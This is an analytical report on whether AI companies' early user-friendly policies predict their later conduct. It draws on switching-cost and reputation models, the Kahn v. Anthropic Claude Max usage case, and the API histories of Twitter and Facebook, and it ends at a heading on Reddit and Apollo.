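# How well AI companies' early user-friendly policies predict their later conduct

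## What early user-friendly policies are, and why companies may withdraw them

A user-friendly policy is a rule or practice by which a company gives something up to benefit its users or the outside developers who build on its products. Technology companies often adopt such policies early, while they are still trying to attract users. They offer a service for free, keep advertising out of it, publish their software, or let anyone build on their data. Some companies later withdraw or materially weaken these policies, which is called a reversal. AI companies have adopted many such policies, and people and businesses have arranged their work around them, so it matters in practice how well an early policy predicts what a company does once it has its users.

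The policies at issue fall into six kinds:

- Access policies settle who may use a service or build on it, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software uses a company's service or data. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut off the coding tool Windsurf after reports that its competitor OpenAI might buy it, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.
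- Price policies include free tiers and flat subscriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended free access to ChatGPT in February 2026 by remarking that it has more free users in Texas than Claude has users in the whole United States, a statement reproduced in PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*.
- Data-use policies limit what a company does with what users type. In Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats.
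- Openness policies govern what outsiders may copy and run. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's servers, and in October 2026 Meta released one, Muse Spark Open, that Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked well ahead of every other American open model.
- Advertising policies keep paid messages out of a product or confine them to part of it. "Claude will remain ad-free" is the wording of Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026.
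- Continuity policies concern how long a product stays available. In August 2025, after complaints about the sudden removal of the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, Altman told users that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before retiring it.

Some user-friendly policies are practices rather than promises. A company that ends a free tier, for example, may not have broken a promise. A commitment is a statement about future conduct that a company invites others to rely on, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Consumers usually deal with a company under its terms of service, a standard contract that the company usually reserves the right to change, so a commitment needs the support of a binding device. A binding device is anything that makes withdrawing the commitment impossible or damaging to the company, such as a licence, a charter, a separate contract, a law or a credible threat that customers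 will leave.

Binding commitments still leave companies some freedom to change their policies. A company may be unable to take back software it has already released under an open licence, but it can relicense the software, which means releasing later versions under stricter terms. Users who object can then fork the project and continue developing it independently from the last openly licensed version. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but they have considerable discretion in how they do so.

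### The commitment problem

Companies make their early promises when they know least about what keeping them will cost. Users join partly because of the promise, then form habits, store files and build software around the product. The company bears the cost of the promise later, after it has learned what its servers cost, what advertisers would pay and how many users would leave if it broke the promise.

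In a February post, for example, Anthropic ruled out advertising in Claude, arguing that advertising incentives tend to expand once a business lets them in. The post also left room to change the policy, promising that the company would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to do so. Eight months later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising model in the filing, but did find at least $269bn owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing. Nobody could have known in February whether subscriptions and business contracts would cover bills of that size for as long as users expected the promise to last.

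Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called the general hazard "post-contractual opportunistic behavior". One party waits until the other has sunk money or effort into the relationship, then presses for better terms. The early promise need not have been a lie. A founder can sincerely intend to keep a product free of advertising and, five years later, face incentives that did not exist when they made the promise.

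A contract that fixed every future price and quality level would protect users, but such contracts are hard to write for a product that changes every few months. Manufacturers have sometimes used second-sourcing instead, licensing a rival to make the same part so that buyers have another supplier. Without protection of this kind, whether a company keeps its promise depends on how hard it is for users to leave and how much the company would lose if they did.

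### Why the bargain comes first

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment specific to one seller that the buyer would have to repeat with another, such as the paperwork of changing banks, the hours spent learning a piece of software, or the miles saved up with one airline. For someone who uses a chatbot at work, it might be a store of past conversations or instructions tuned to one model. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are high enough that users stay after terms worsen.

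*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the standard model in its simplest form. Two identical companies compete for one user over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. Suppose the competitive price, which just covers the cost of serving the user, is 50 in each period, and the switching cost is 30.

In the second period, the user already has a supplier. A rival can charge 50 without losing money, but switching costs the user another 30, so the current supplier can charge just under 80, keep the user and earn about 30 above cost. Both companies foresee this in the first period, so each will give up as much as 30 to sign the user up, and their competition drives the opening price down to 20. If the service costs c to provide and switching costs s, the early price is c − s and the later price is c + s.

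Over the two periods the user pays 20 + 80 = 100, the same as for two periods at 50, so the user is no worse off even though the price quadruples. The company makes no profit overall. If the companies are identical, the user doesn't need to foresee the increase to get this deal, because competition for the later profit drives down the early price anyway. A company that charges 20 and promises never to charge more loses 60 over the two periods, so the promise makes sense only if its costs are about to fall or it expects money from another source, such as advertisers.

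Falling costs in AI make prices harder to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that customers' cost per task fell 40% between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, according to the company's filing. A lower cost to customers doesn't rule out lock-in. If the cost of service in the example fell from 50 to 30 between the periods, the later price would be 60, which is lower than 80 but still 30 above cost. A better test for lock-in is to compare the price with what a rival would charge for the same work.

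Farrell and Klemperer think real markets are messier than their simplest model, and several of their reasons apply to AI products.

One is that the early price may have a floor. If the switching cost in the example rises to 70, the later price becomes 120 and the early price should fall to −20. But companies rarely pay people to use a product, partly because that would attract people who take the money and leave. If the price stops at zero, the user pays 120 over the two periods for a service that costs 100 to provide, and the company either keeps the extra 20 or spends it on marketing. A free chatbot may be a case where even a price of zero is too high to make up for what comes later.

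Farrell and Klemperer point out that a company can also exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality, as easily as by raising prices, and that fixing the price by contract does little good if quality is left open. Usage limits are an obvious source of such disputes. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US judge has let key claims proceed over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max subscriptions, but dismissed others. The claims are unproven, but they concern how much service a fixed price buys, which subscribers can't tell from the price itself.

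A company that must charge old and new users the same price has to compromise between exploiting its existing users and attracting new ones. In one model that Farrell and Klemperer summarise, that price is lower when the market is growing fast and when companies give more weight to future profits. Slower growth or higher interest rates therefore raise it. On this reasoning, a company is least likely to withdraw a generous policy while new users still outnumber those already locked in, so its conduct during those years is a poor guide to what it will do later.

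The empirical evidence for this is less certain. Studies of particular markets have found sizeable switching costs. In Norwegian banking, for example, they were about 4% of the value of a customer's loan. Farrell and Klemperer think it more likely than not that switching costs raise prices and profits overall, but they knew of no convincing field evidence for the effect on profits, only supportive laboratory results.

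The usual proposal for helping consumers is to lower switching costs. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* (2026) recommends this, along with restoring competition and enforcing existing law more firmly. In the two-period example, cutting the switching cost from 30 to 5 lowers the later price to 55 but raises the early price to 45, so consumers should expect fewer introductory offers.

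### When reputation is enough

Lock-in explains why a company would gain by breaking its word, but the company may still keep it because broken promises drive customers away. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the fear of losing customers is enough by itself to make a company keep its promises. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty, but also that every customer learns of any breach at once and stops buying from the company that committed it.

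Even when word spreads that well, Klein and Leffler found that reputation can fail. A company selling at the bare competitive price earns nothing extra from future sales, so it loses nothing by cheating today. Reputation keeps a company honest only if the present value of its future profit from continuing customers exceeds the one-off gain from breaking its word.

The condition fits on one line. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking the promise, L the profit the company then loses every year afterwards, and r its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future money against money in hand. A loss of L every year for good is worth L/r today, so the company keeps the promise when

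G < L/r.

If G = 100 and L = 20, then at a discount rate of 10%, L/r is 20/0.10 = 200, twice the gain, so the company keeps its promise. At 30%, L/r is 20/0.30, or about 67, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks it. The promise, the users and the managers' characters are the same in both cases. The tipping point is a discount rate of 20%, where L/r equals G.

Lock-in lowers L, the yearly loss. If most of the users who would like to leave find switching too much trouble, L might be 8 instead of 20, and even the patient company, with its 10% discount rate, would gain 100 and lose only 80 by withdrawing the policy. A shortage of cash raises r, the discount rate. A company that can borrow only on harsh terms, or that may not exist in three years, places little value on profits in year ten. If its chance of failure is one in five each year, a company that would otherwise discount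 at 10% behaves roughly as if its rate were 30%. A larger user base raises both the gain and the loss, so size alone doesn't determine whether withdrawing the policy is profitable.

L is also easy to overestimate for free users. They pay nothing and cost money to serve, so a company loses little profit when one leaves, unless it expects to earn from that person later. Advertising is one way to earn from free users, which may be why companies bring it to their free tiers first. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026).

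The other weak point is the assumption that everyone learns of a breach. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating is more profitable when customers forget a breach or are newcomers who never heard of it. A young consumer market has many of both. If a company quietly sends questions to a cheaper model and no one can tell, L is close to zero, however much users would have objected. MacLeod surveyed later work on how parties enforce incomplete contracts and found that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the characteristics of the good or service traded. Reputation should therefore protect a ban on visible advertisements much better than a promise about how carefully a model thinks.

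A company can deliberately raise L. Klein and Leffler treat spending on a brand as a kind of hostage, because the company recovers the money only if customers keep coming back. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against advertising in chatbots, which PPC Land priced in the millions of dollars, is an example. It taught a large audience to associate Claude with the absence of ads, and that association would be worth much less if Anthropic introduced them. The campaign cost little, however, compared with computing bills in the hundreds of billions.

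### Three explanations of a reversal

The models describe incentives, but they don't establish why a particular company changes a particular policy. There are three rival explanations.

The best-known explanation for why companies withdraw user-friendly policies comes from the writer Cory Doctorow's *Tiktok's enshittification*, published on his blog Pluralistic in January 2023. He argued that platforms first treat their users well, then worsen the service for users to benefit business customers, and finally exploit the business customers to benefit themselves. His main example is Amazon, which sold goods below cost, tied customers in with prepaid shipping and e-books that work only on its own system, and used the resulting audience to attract independent sellers. By Doctorow's figures, those sellers now pay more than 45% of the sale price in fees. He adds that platforms have to limit how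 far they exploit people, since even locked-in users will leave if treated badly enough, and that platforms try to prevent this by closing off tools that make leaving easy, as when Twitter restricted its API.

Doctorow's theory is more specific than a general complaint about greed because it holds that lock-in comes first and is deliberate. In *The enshittification multiverse*, a Pluralistic post of April 2026, he wrote that switching costs must already be high and that there must be a degree of intent: someone sets out to reduce other people's choices, then exploits their inability to leave. Driving a hard bargain from a position of strength does not count. He wrote that AI companies could raise prices, insert advertisements or route questions to cheaper models, and that chatbots make such conduct unusually easy to hide because a user cannot tell a paid recommendation from an ordinary mistake.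 He also thought the companies' losses were so large that they would be strongly tempted to do all this, and might go bankrupt anyway. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3bn in half a year makes its bankruptcy look less certain than he supposed, but does not show that the temptation is any weaker.

Others have applied this account to ChatGPT's advertisements, including the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *OpenAI's New Business Model*. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, adds that OpenAI's assurance that advertisements do not influence answers is a marketing pitch and creates no obligation, which in this report's terms makes it a commitment without a binding device.

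Doctorow chose his platforms because they got worse, so his examples cannot provide a base rate, the share of comparable past commitments that companies kept or reversed over a given time. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, because a company may make the same public statements whether or not it planned to treat users worse.

Economists of the investment school would see nothing sinister in this history. In their view, early generosity is a cost of finding customers, like the gifts banks offer for opening an account. Informed users know this, expect prices to rise later, and decide whether the whole package is worth having. In the two-period example, the person who pays 80 in the second period paid only 20 in the first, so these economists would not call the higher price a betrayal. Their view also explains why people keep accepting such offers after decades of experience with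 them, which Doctorow's view does not easily explain.

Klemperer warns that early bargains often fail to compensate buyers in full. Explicit commitments raise a further difficulty. Users who read that a product is "free for now" can take the end of the free period into account, but users who believe a promise that it will stay free of advertising have no reason to expect any. The investment view is therefore a far better defense of ending a generous practice than of breaking a promise.

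The remaining explanation is that circumstances changed. Spammers overrun a free service, a supplier doubles its prices, or a legislature changes the rules, and a policy that was sensible when the company adopted it becomes harmful or ruinous. This explanation is strongest when users themselves would want the policy to change. Few would hold a company to open access if it mainly served fraudsters. Regulation can also lead a company to withdraw a policy it still supports. When Meta would not say in September 2026 whether it would openly release the weights of its Muse Spark 1.3 model, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models.

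Meta's conduct that year also shows that policies can become more favourable to users. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta released a small model under a permissive licence in August, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in favour of open source. Muse Spark Open was out by mid-October. It would therefore have been wrong, or at least premature, to read the September silence as the start of less favourable terms for users.

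Costs are always changing and there is always some abuse, so a company can nearly always cite events as a respectable reason for a change it wanted anyway. The competing explanations for a change still lead to different expectations about who loses, when, and with how much warning.

| Explanation | Who loses | When | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform decay | Users first, then the developers and sellers who followed them; worst for those least able to leave | In stages, after each group is locked in | Little, with small steps or changes that are hard to see |
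| Ordinary investment | Late joiners who missed the bargain, and people who misjudged how hard leaving would be | As growth slows or an introductory period ends | Present from the start, in terms that call the offer temporary |
| Real news | Whoever causes the new cost or risk, locked in or not | Soon after an event with a date | As much as the event allows: days for an attack, months for a law |

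Real cases seldom fit just one explanation. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms on 28 August 2025, it gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to let it train on their chats. It also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic said the change would improve its models and strengthen safeguards against scams and abuse. Doctorow's account would not lead one to expect six weeks' notice or a setting that users can change at any time. But Anthropic cited no particular event, and it exempted business customers and developers using its API, even though scammers can use an API too. The exemption makes more sense given that businesses negotiate over confidentiality and can take large contracts elsewhere, while consumers who did not want to choose had to stop using Claude.

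Windsurf, a developer that had built its product on Claude, lost access after reports that OpenAI was buying it. This can be seen as a reasonable response to the news, since few companies want to supply a direct competitor. Brookings treats it as a platform owner using its position against a firm that depended on it. Both descriptions fit the facts, and both offer much the same lesson to developers deciding what to build on, which is that access lasted only until the supplier had a strong enough reason to end it.

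## Establishing exactly what was promised

Whether Anthropic treated Windsurf unfairly depends partly on what it had told Windsurf to expect. Judging any company accused of breaking its word therefore starts with the exact wording of the original statement, its date, who made it, and what the speaker reserved the right to do. The reservation is the easiest part to lose in retelling, as with Anthropic's post on advertising, which left room for the company to change its mind.

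### A scale of commitments

Some statements cost a company almost nothing to abandon, and others it cannot take back at all. From weakest to strongest:

1. An executive's remark. Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, which ranks it below other ways of making money but doesn't rule it out.
2. A published policy that the company may change. Anthropic's advertising post belongs here. The company put it in writing under its own name, but needs nobody's agreement to replace it.
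3. A specific factual or numerical marketing claim. When Anthropic sold its Claude Max subscriptions as "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan, it gave buyers something they could measure.
4. A negotiated contract term. Anthropic can't reduce what it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing by editing a web page. A large business customer can protect itself in the same way by writing prices or confidentiality into its own contract with an AI company.
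5. An irrevocable grant. The French company Mistral released its Mistral 7B model in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so it cannot withdraw permission from people who have a copy and follow the licence.

The scale ranks statements by how hard they are to take back, not by how likely the company is to take them back. A founder may honour a casual remark for decades, even though it would be easy to withdraw. A marketing claim ranks above a published policy because courts have long experience with false statements about products. A company can stop advertising a number whenever it likes, but the number was still either true or false for the people who had already paid.

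A statement can also become more binding. Altman's assurance that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o was a remark, but it would have become a contract term if a business customer had got it written into an agreement.

### Tense, and the right to change

"We do not train on your chats" describes what a company does now. If the company starts training on chats next year and announces the change, the statement was still true when published. The same change would contradict "We will not train on your chats", which is about the future. "We have no plans to train on your chats" is weaker than either, because the company can change its plans at any time.

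The present tense does have one advantage for users. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) explains that companies in the United States disclose their data practices mostly voluntarily, and that the Federal Trade Commission polices those disclosures for accuracy. A company can therefore get into trouble immediately for a false "we do not", although a true one is little evidence of what the company will do next year.

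A company may say "we will not" in a document that it can later rewrite. A unilateral change clause sets out when a provider may amend its terms or service. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020), which classified potentially unfair clauses in consumer contracts, found that the largest group of these clauses let the provider make changes for any reason, at any time and without notice. Academia.edu, a site for sharing academic papers, reserved the right to modify its service and terms "at any time and without prior notice".

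Many companies notify users of new terms, but that is different from asking permission. *RAFT* (2021), a set of text-classification tasks for language models, includes a definition of the "contract by using" clause, which binds consumers simply because they use a service, even if they haven't ticked a box to accept its terms. Under such a clause, a user who ignores an email about new terms and keeps using the service may have accepted them.

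Advance notice of a policy change mainly gives users time to leave or change a setting, and many do neither. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their data. What happens to users who do nothing is therefore worth checking, along with how many days' warning they get and whether existing customers can keep the old terms.

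### Recovering the old wording

Companies overwrite their web pages, so the words a user relied on may have disappeared. Some companies keep earlier versions available. For example, xAI, which develops the Grok models, links to dated previous versions from its terms page. Where these versions exist, they are the best place to start, because a company can hardly dispute its own copy.

Open Terms Archive, an independent project, tracks the terms of online services and publishes changes to them. Its entry on Anthropic's 2025 change on training data, Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), gives the old and new consent rules and the date the new one would take effect, and reports that Anthropic emailed users about the change. Wheeler also notes that the new policy added device location to the data the service collects automatically, a smaller change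 that was easy to overlook in the argument about training.

For most other pages, researchers can use the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. If a page has moved, a search under its current address may find nothing from before the move. Tao and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's privacy policy, which used to be in the API section of the site, and they found it using the archive's map of the site. Saved copies also give only a range of dates for a change. If the March copy has the old wording and the June copy has the new, the company made the change between those dates, and the effective date printed on the policy may narrow the range.

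Researchers can miss a promise that was added and removed between saved copies of a policy. Amos and colleagues took at most one copy of each site's policy from each half of the year, which is sensible for a study of two decades. But a company could have added an assurance in April and removed it in August without it ever appearing in their collection. Anyone tracing a single promise should check every available copy from around the relevant dates.

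Comparing two versions of a policy is fairly mechanical. Tao and colleagues split each version into sentences, set aside the identical ones, and matched each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. They counted a pair as a modification if its similarity score was above 0.5, and otherwise counted the old sentence as deleted. They counted any leftover new sentences as additions. For someone checking a promise, the deletions are the most important to read closely, because an assurance the company has dropped won't appear in the current text.

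The promise may also appear outside the main policy. Amos and colleagues found that more than 20% of websites had a privacy policy that linked to another privacy policy, and Tao and colleagues counted 24 privacy-related help articles from Anthropic alone. Sales pages and emails to customers can matter just as much.

### How often policies change, and in which direction

AI companies rewrite their privacy policies often. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions issued by nine developers up to August 2025. These included 22 from OpenAI since February 2021, 13 from Anthropic since February 2023, and 12 from Mistral and nine from xAI since late 2023. On average, each of these four companies issued a new version roughly every two to two and a half months. Some of the revisions were presumably trivial, but someone who has subscribed for a year has probably been covered by several versions of the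 policy.

Most of the 3,463 sentence-level edits in the study were additions, and the edits were prompted mainly by product releases and action by regulators. Studies of the wider web also find that policies have grown. Amos and colleagues examined 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites and found that policies had doubled in length over twenty years, while the median reading level had risen by a full school grade. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prompted the most widespread changes of the last decade they studied. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) likewise found that policies became harder to read between 1996 and 2021, particularly when new privacy rules arrived.

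*Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations* (2023) used a language model to count the details about flows of personal data in 128 privacy policies. BuzzFeed's and GitHub's policies each had fewer than 60 such details in 2008–2010, but BuzzFeed's later had more than 400 and GitHub's more than 500.

A longer policy is not necessarily worse for users, because a new sentence may disclose an existing practice rather than give the company a new permission. *More Data Types More Problems* (Lovato, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring whether policies became worse for users. It found that the types of personal data mentioned in policies from 1997 to 2019 became more sensitive over time, with spikes around the introduction of new privacy laws. Companies may have been collecting more sensitive data, but the timing of the spikes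 suggests that at least some were disclosing what they already collected.

A policy's text is also an unreliable guide to conduct. Amos and colleagues found that policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies, so a company's practices can get worse while its policy stays the same. The studies are good evidence that policy wording doesn't last long, but they don't measure how many assurances companies withdrew, so they can't provide a base rate for broken promises.

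### A worked case: Kahn v. Anthropic

In June 2026 Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC, sued Anthropic over the way it sold Claude Max. According to *Kahn v Anthropic PBC COMPLAINT* (2026), he upgraded from Pro to Max 5x in January and to Max 20x in April, relying on a sales page that read "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Another subscriber, Solomon Smith, is now a plaintiff.

Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025, offering usage multiples of five and 20 without specifying the period they covered. Customers paid by the month, but Anthropic limited their use over each five-hour session and, under limits it announced in July, over each week. The multiples held for a session but not for a week.

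The plaintiffs took their weekly figures from emails Anthropic sent around 28 July 2025. These told subscribers on each plan how many hours per week most of them could expect to use Sonnet 4, one of its models. Each email gave figures only for the recipient's own plan, so checking the advertised multiples required emails from more than one plan, which Kahn's lawyers put together.

| Plan | Price per month | Expected weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Multiple of Pro, by the week | Multiple advertised |
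|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 40–80 | 1 | – |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | 20 |

Anthropic also advertised Max 20x as a 50% saving over Max 5x, which would be right if customers got four times the usage for twice the price. But by the same figures, they got about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet 4 per week, so each hour cost slightly more on the bigger plan.

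Anthropic replied that customers should have understood the multiples as applying to each session, and pointed to a help page. It also argued that it had never promised fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

Both sides' numbers can be right. Kahn found that fully using one five-hour session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance, so he had room for about seven such sessions a week. If each was worth 20 full Pro sessions, but his weekly allowance was worth only six Pro weekly allowances, a Pro subscriber could fill about 22 sessions in the same week. This estimate is rough because it combines the 2025 emails with Kahn's experience in 2026. But it explains how someone could pay ten times as much as a Pro subscriber, get everything Anthropic says it offered, and still reach the weekly limit after fewer full sessions.

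Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's request to dismiss the case on 6 November 2026. In his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, he called the advertising "plausibly misleading" because people who pay monthly could reasonably expect five or 20 times more usage per month. The sales page said that usage limits applied, but the explanation that the multiples were per session was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, according to a line of the ruling quoted by Constantin.

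The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation survived, as did Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a California law against deceptive sales practices. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under that law because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend the dismissed claims. The deadline was 2 December, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026).

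Tse has not found that Anthropic deceived anyone. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether a significant portion of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Courts rarely dismiss a case on that ground. Still, the ruling can help people decide what to rely on. Subscribers could proceed with a claim based on a number on the sales page, but not with one based on the expectation that limits would stay the same for a month they had already paid for, at least as the plaintiffs first argued it.

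Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has since replaced Max 20x with a plan called Ultra, which has the same $200 price and ten times Pro's weekly capacity. It also reports that the $100 plan now offers five times Pro's capacity both per session and per week. The advertised multiple on the $200 plan has therefore halved, from 20 to 10. But if the plaintiffs' figure of six was still accurate before the change, the plan's weekly allowance has increased relative to Pro, and comparing only the advertised multiples would wrongly suggest a cut.

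### Common misreadings

People who feel let down often treat a remark as a pledge, reading "last resort" as "never" and "no plans to" as "will not". It helps to check the company's later conduct against its original words. Altman called advertisements a "last resort", so OpenAI could introduce them without contradicting him, though one might fairly ask whether it had tried everything else first. Anthropic said Claude "will remain ad-free", so any advertisement in Claude would contradict that statement.

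An unwelcome change is not always a breach. A company that reserved the right to change its terms and followed its own notice procedure may have broken no promise. The change can still be a reversal, and it belongs in the company's record even if no court would object.

However, reserving the right to change an offer does not excuse an inaccurate description of the current one. Anthropic's sales page for Claude also carried a notice that "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion", but the misrepresentation claim went ahead.

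## What platform companies did with their early promises

Most AI companies have had only a few years to keep or break their early promises. Older platform companies have had fifteen or twenty, which is long enough to see what happened to the policies that first attracted developers and users.

### Twitter

Twitter opened a free API in 2006, soon after it launched. Developers used it to build clients (apps for reading and posting tweets), and Twitter adopted some of their ideas. Loren Brichter's client Tweetie introduced the gesture of pulling down a list to refresh it, and in 2010 Twitter bought the app and made it the official iPhone client. From then on, Twitter was competing with developers who used its API, and in March 2011 it advised them not to build clients that reproduced its own.

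In August 2012, Twitter turned the advice into a rule, announcing that a client would need its permission to serve more than about 100,000 users (Twitter, 2012). Clients already above that size could double in size before the limit applied, and developers had six months to move to the new version of the API. Twitter said it wanted to prevent abuse and give users a consistent experience. It also promised that it "will not be shutting down client applications" that were already over the limit. Permission was hard to get. Tweetro, a client for Windows 8, reached the cap within three months, and Twitter replied that it discouraged apps of that kind, according to *What happens when a Twitter client hits the token limit* (2012).

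Six years later Twitter made the surviving clients worse by retiring the channels they used to update timelines live and send notifications, a change it had announced in December 2017. MarTech's *Tweetbot & Twitterrific remove features no longer available* reported that the replacement cost between $389 and $2,899 a month. Paul Haddad, who made the client Tweetbot, calculated that this came to more than $11 a month for each account.

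When Twitter shut down old API channels that outside apps used, it blamed ageing technology. It told its staff that it was not "setting out to 'kill' 3rd party clients", in an email quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Twitter destroys outside apps again by killing the API*. Many users suspected that the real reason was advertising, which the clients didn't show. *Twitter Company Email Addresses Why It's #BreakingMyTwitter* (2018) collected their reactions and a defence from Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division. He argued that a company can hardly redesign its product while keeping an API steady for everyone else. Twitter also pointed out that fewer than 1% of its developers used the old channels, but people had installed the five leading clients six million times since 2014.

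Twitter then became more generous. In 2021 it gave academic researchers free access to as many as 10 million posts a month, according to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), and it dropped its rule against third-party apps that copied its own. At the end of that year, the company's direction gave reason for optimism.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023 the company cut off Tweetbot and other clients without warning, breaking a promise it had kept for more than ten years. On 2 February it announced that free access to the rest of the API would end in a week. Daring Fireball's *Twitter Is Turning Off All Free Access to Their APIs Next Week* (2023) noted that the company hadn't yet set a price. Poynter (2023) reported that Twitter then delayed the change by "a few days", citing what it called immense enthusiasm for it.

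Musk said the fee for API access was a response to abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". Kaicheng Yang, who led development of Botometer, a free tool for detecting automated accounts, doubted that a fee would help. Yang told Hendrix (2023), in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*, that many bot makers control the ordinary Twitter app through simulated Android phones, so the fee would mainly affect researchers. Musk's likelier motive was money. The Washington Times (2023) described the charges as a way to recover some of the revenue lost when advertisers left, and Musk's purchase had also left the company with about $13bn of debt.

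The new prices made large-scale research unaffordable. Researchers had been able to cheaply buy the Decahose, a sample of 10% of all tweets. According to an open letter published by Nieman Lab, the most expensive new tier, at $210,000 a month, supplied 80% fewer tweets than the Decahose for about 400 times the price.

A survey of 167 researchers found that more than 100 projects had stopped or moved to other platforms, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Researchers whose work had suffered had the most reason to answer, so the survey shows that the harm was widespread but not what share of all Twitter research it affected. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies using Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year had grown by a median of 25%, then fell by 13% after the company began charging.

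If the number of studies had kept growing at the median rate of 25%, there would have been 125 for every 100 the year before. There were 87, about 30% fewer. That estimate of the loss is probably too high, because the median includes early years when a few papers made a large percentage difference. But Murtfeldt and colleagues think much of the 2024 work used data that researchers had collected before the change. If so, the first year's fall understates the eventual loss.

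### Facebook Platform

Facebook opened its Platform to developers in May 2007. Their apps could run inside Facebook and, if a user agreed, read information about that user's friends without the friends' consent. Zynga, which built FarmVille and other games on the Platform, accounted for 12% of Facebook's revenue by 2011.

In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. It presented the change as a privacy measure. Six4Three, a developer whose app searched friends' photos for people in swimwear, sued Facebook and obtained internal company emails through the lawsuit. A UK parliamentary committee seized copies of the emails and published more than 200 pages of them in December 2018.

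The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, concluded that Facebook had "whitelisted" some companies, letting them keep full access to friends' data after the change (The Washington Post, 2018). They included Airbnb, Netflix, Lyft and the dating service Badoo, but Facebook refused Ticketmaster. DIGIT described a narrower privilege that let people see which of their friends used the same app. Collins also highlighted discussions about linking access to friends' data to a developer's value to Facebook, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove*. Facebook replied that Six4Three had "cherrypicked" the emails, denied giving major advertisers preferential access, and stood by its decision to stop people sharing their friends' data.

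The emails came from Facebook's opponent in a lawsuit, and a politician investigating the company chose which to publish. They are still good evidence that Facebook considered money and rivals when deciding who got data. For example, Mark Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, Twitter's new video app, on the day it launched in January 2013, over a year before the privacy announcement.

Privacy could still have been a real reason for the 2014 change. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million people through an app that used the friends permission, and the change closed that route. Developers lost access to friends' data, but those friends gained protection they should have had from the start. The exemptions are harder to justify. If privacy had been the only concern, Facebook would have had little reason to treat Airbnb differently from Ticketmaster,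 and Collins could not establish how Facebook chose which companies to exempt.

The scandal broke in 2018 and led to much tighter limits. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), these ended every permitted method of collecting Facebook data systematically. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since restored some access for researchers. It decides which accounts they can see partly by follower count, and has changed the cutoff over time. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that these changes improved coverage, but described them as a vivid example of how much discretion the company has.

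### Reddit and Apollo

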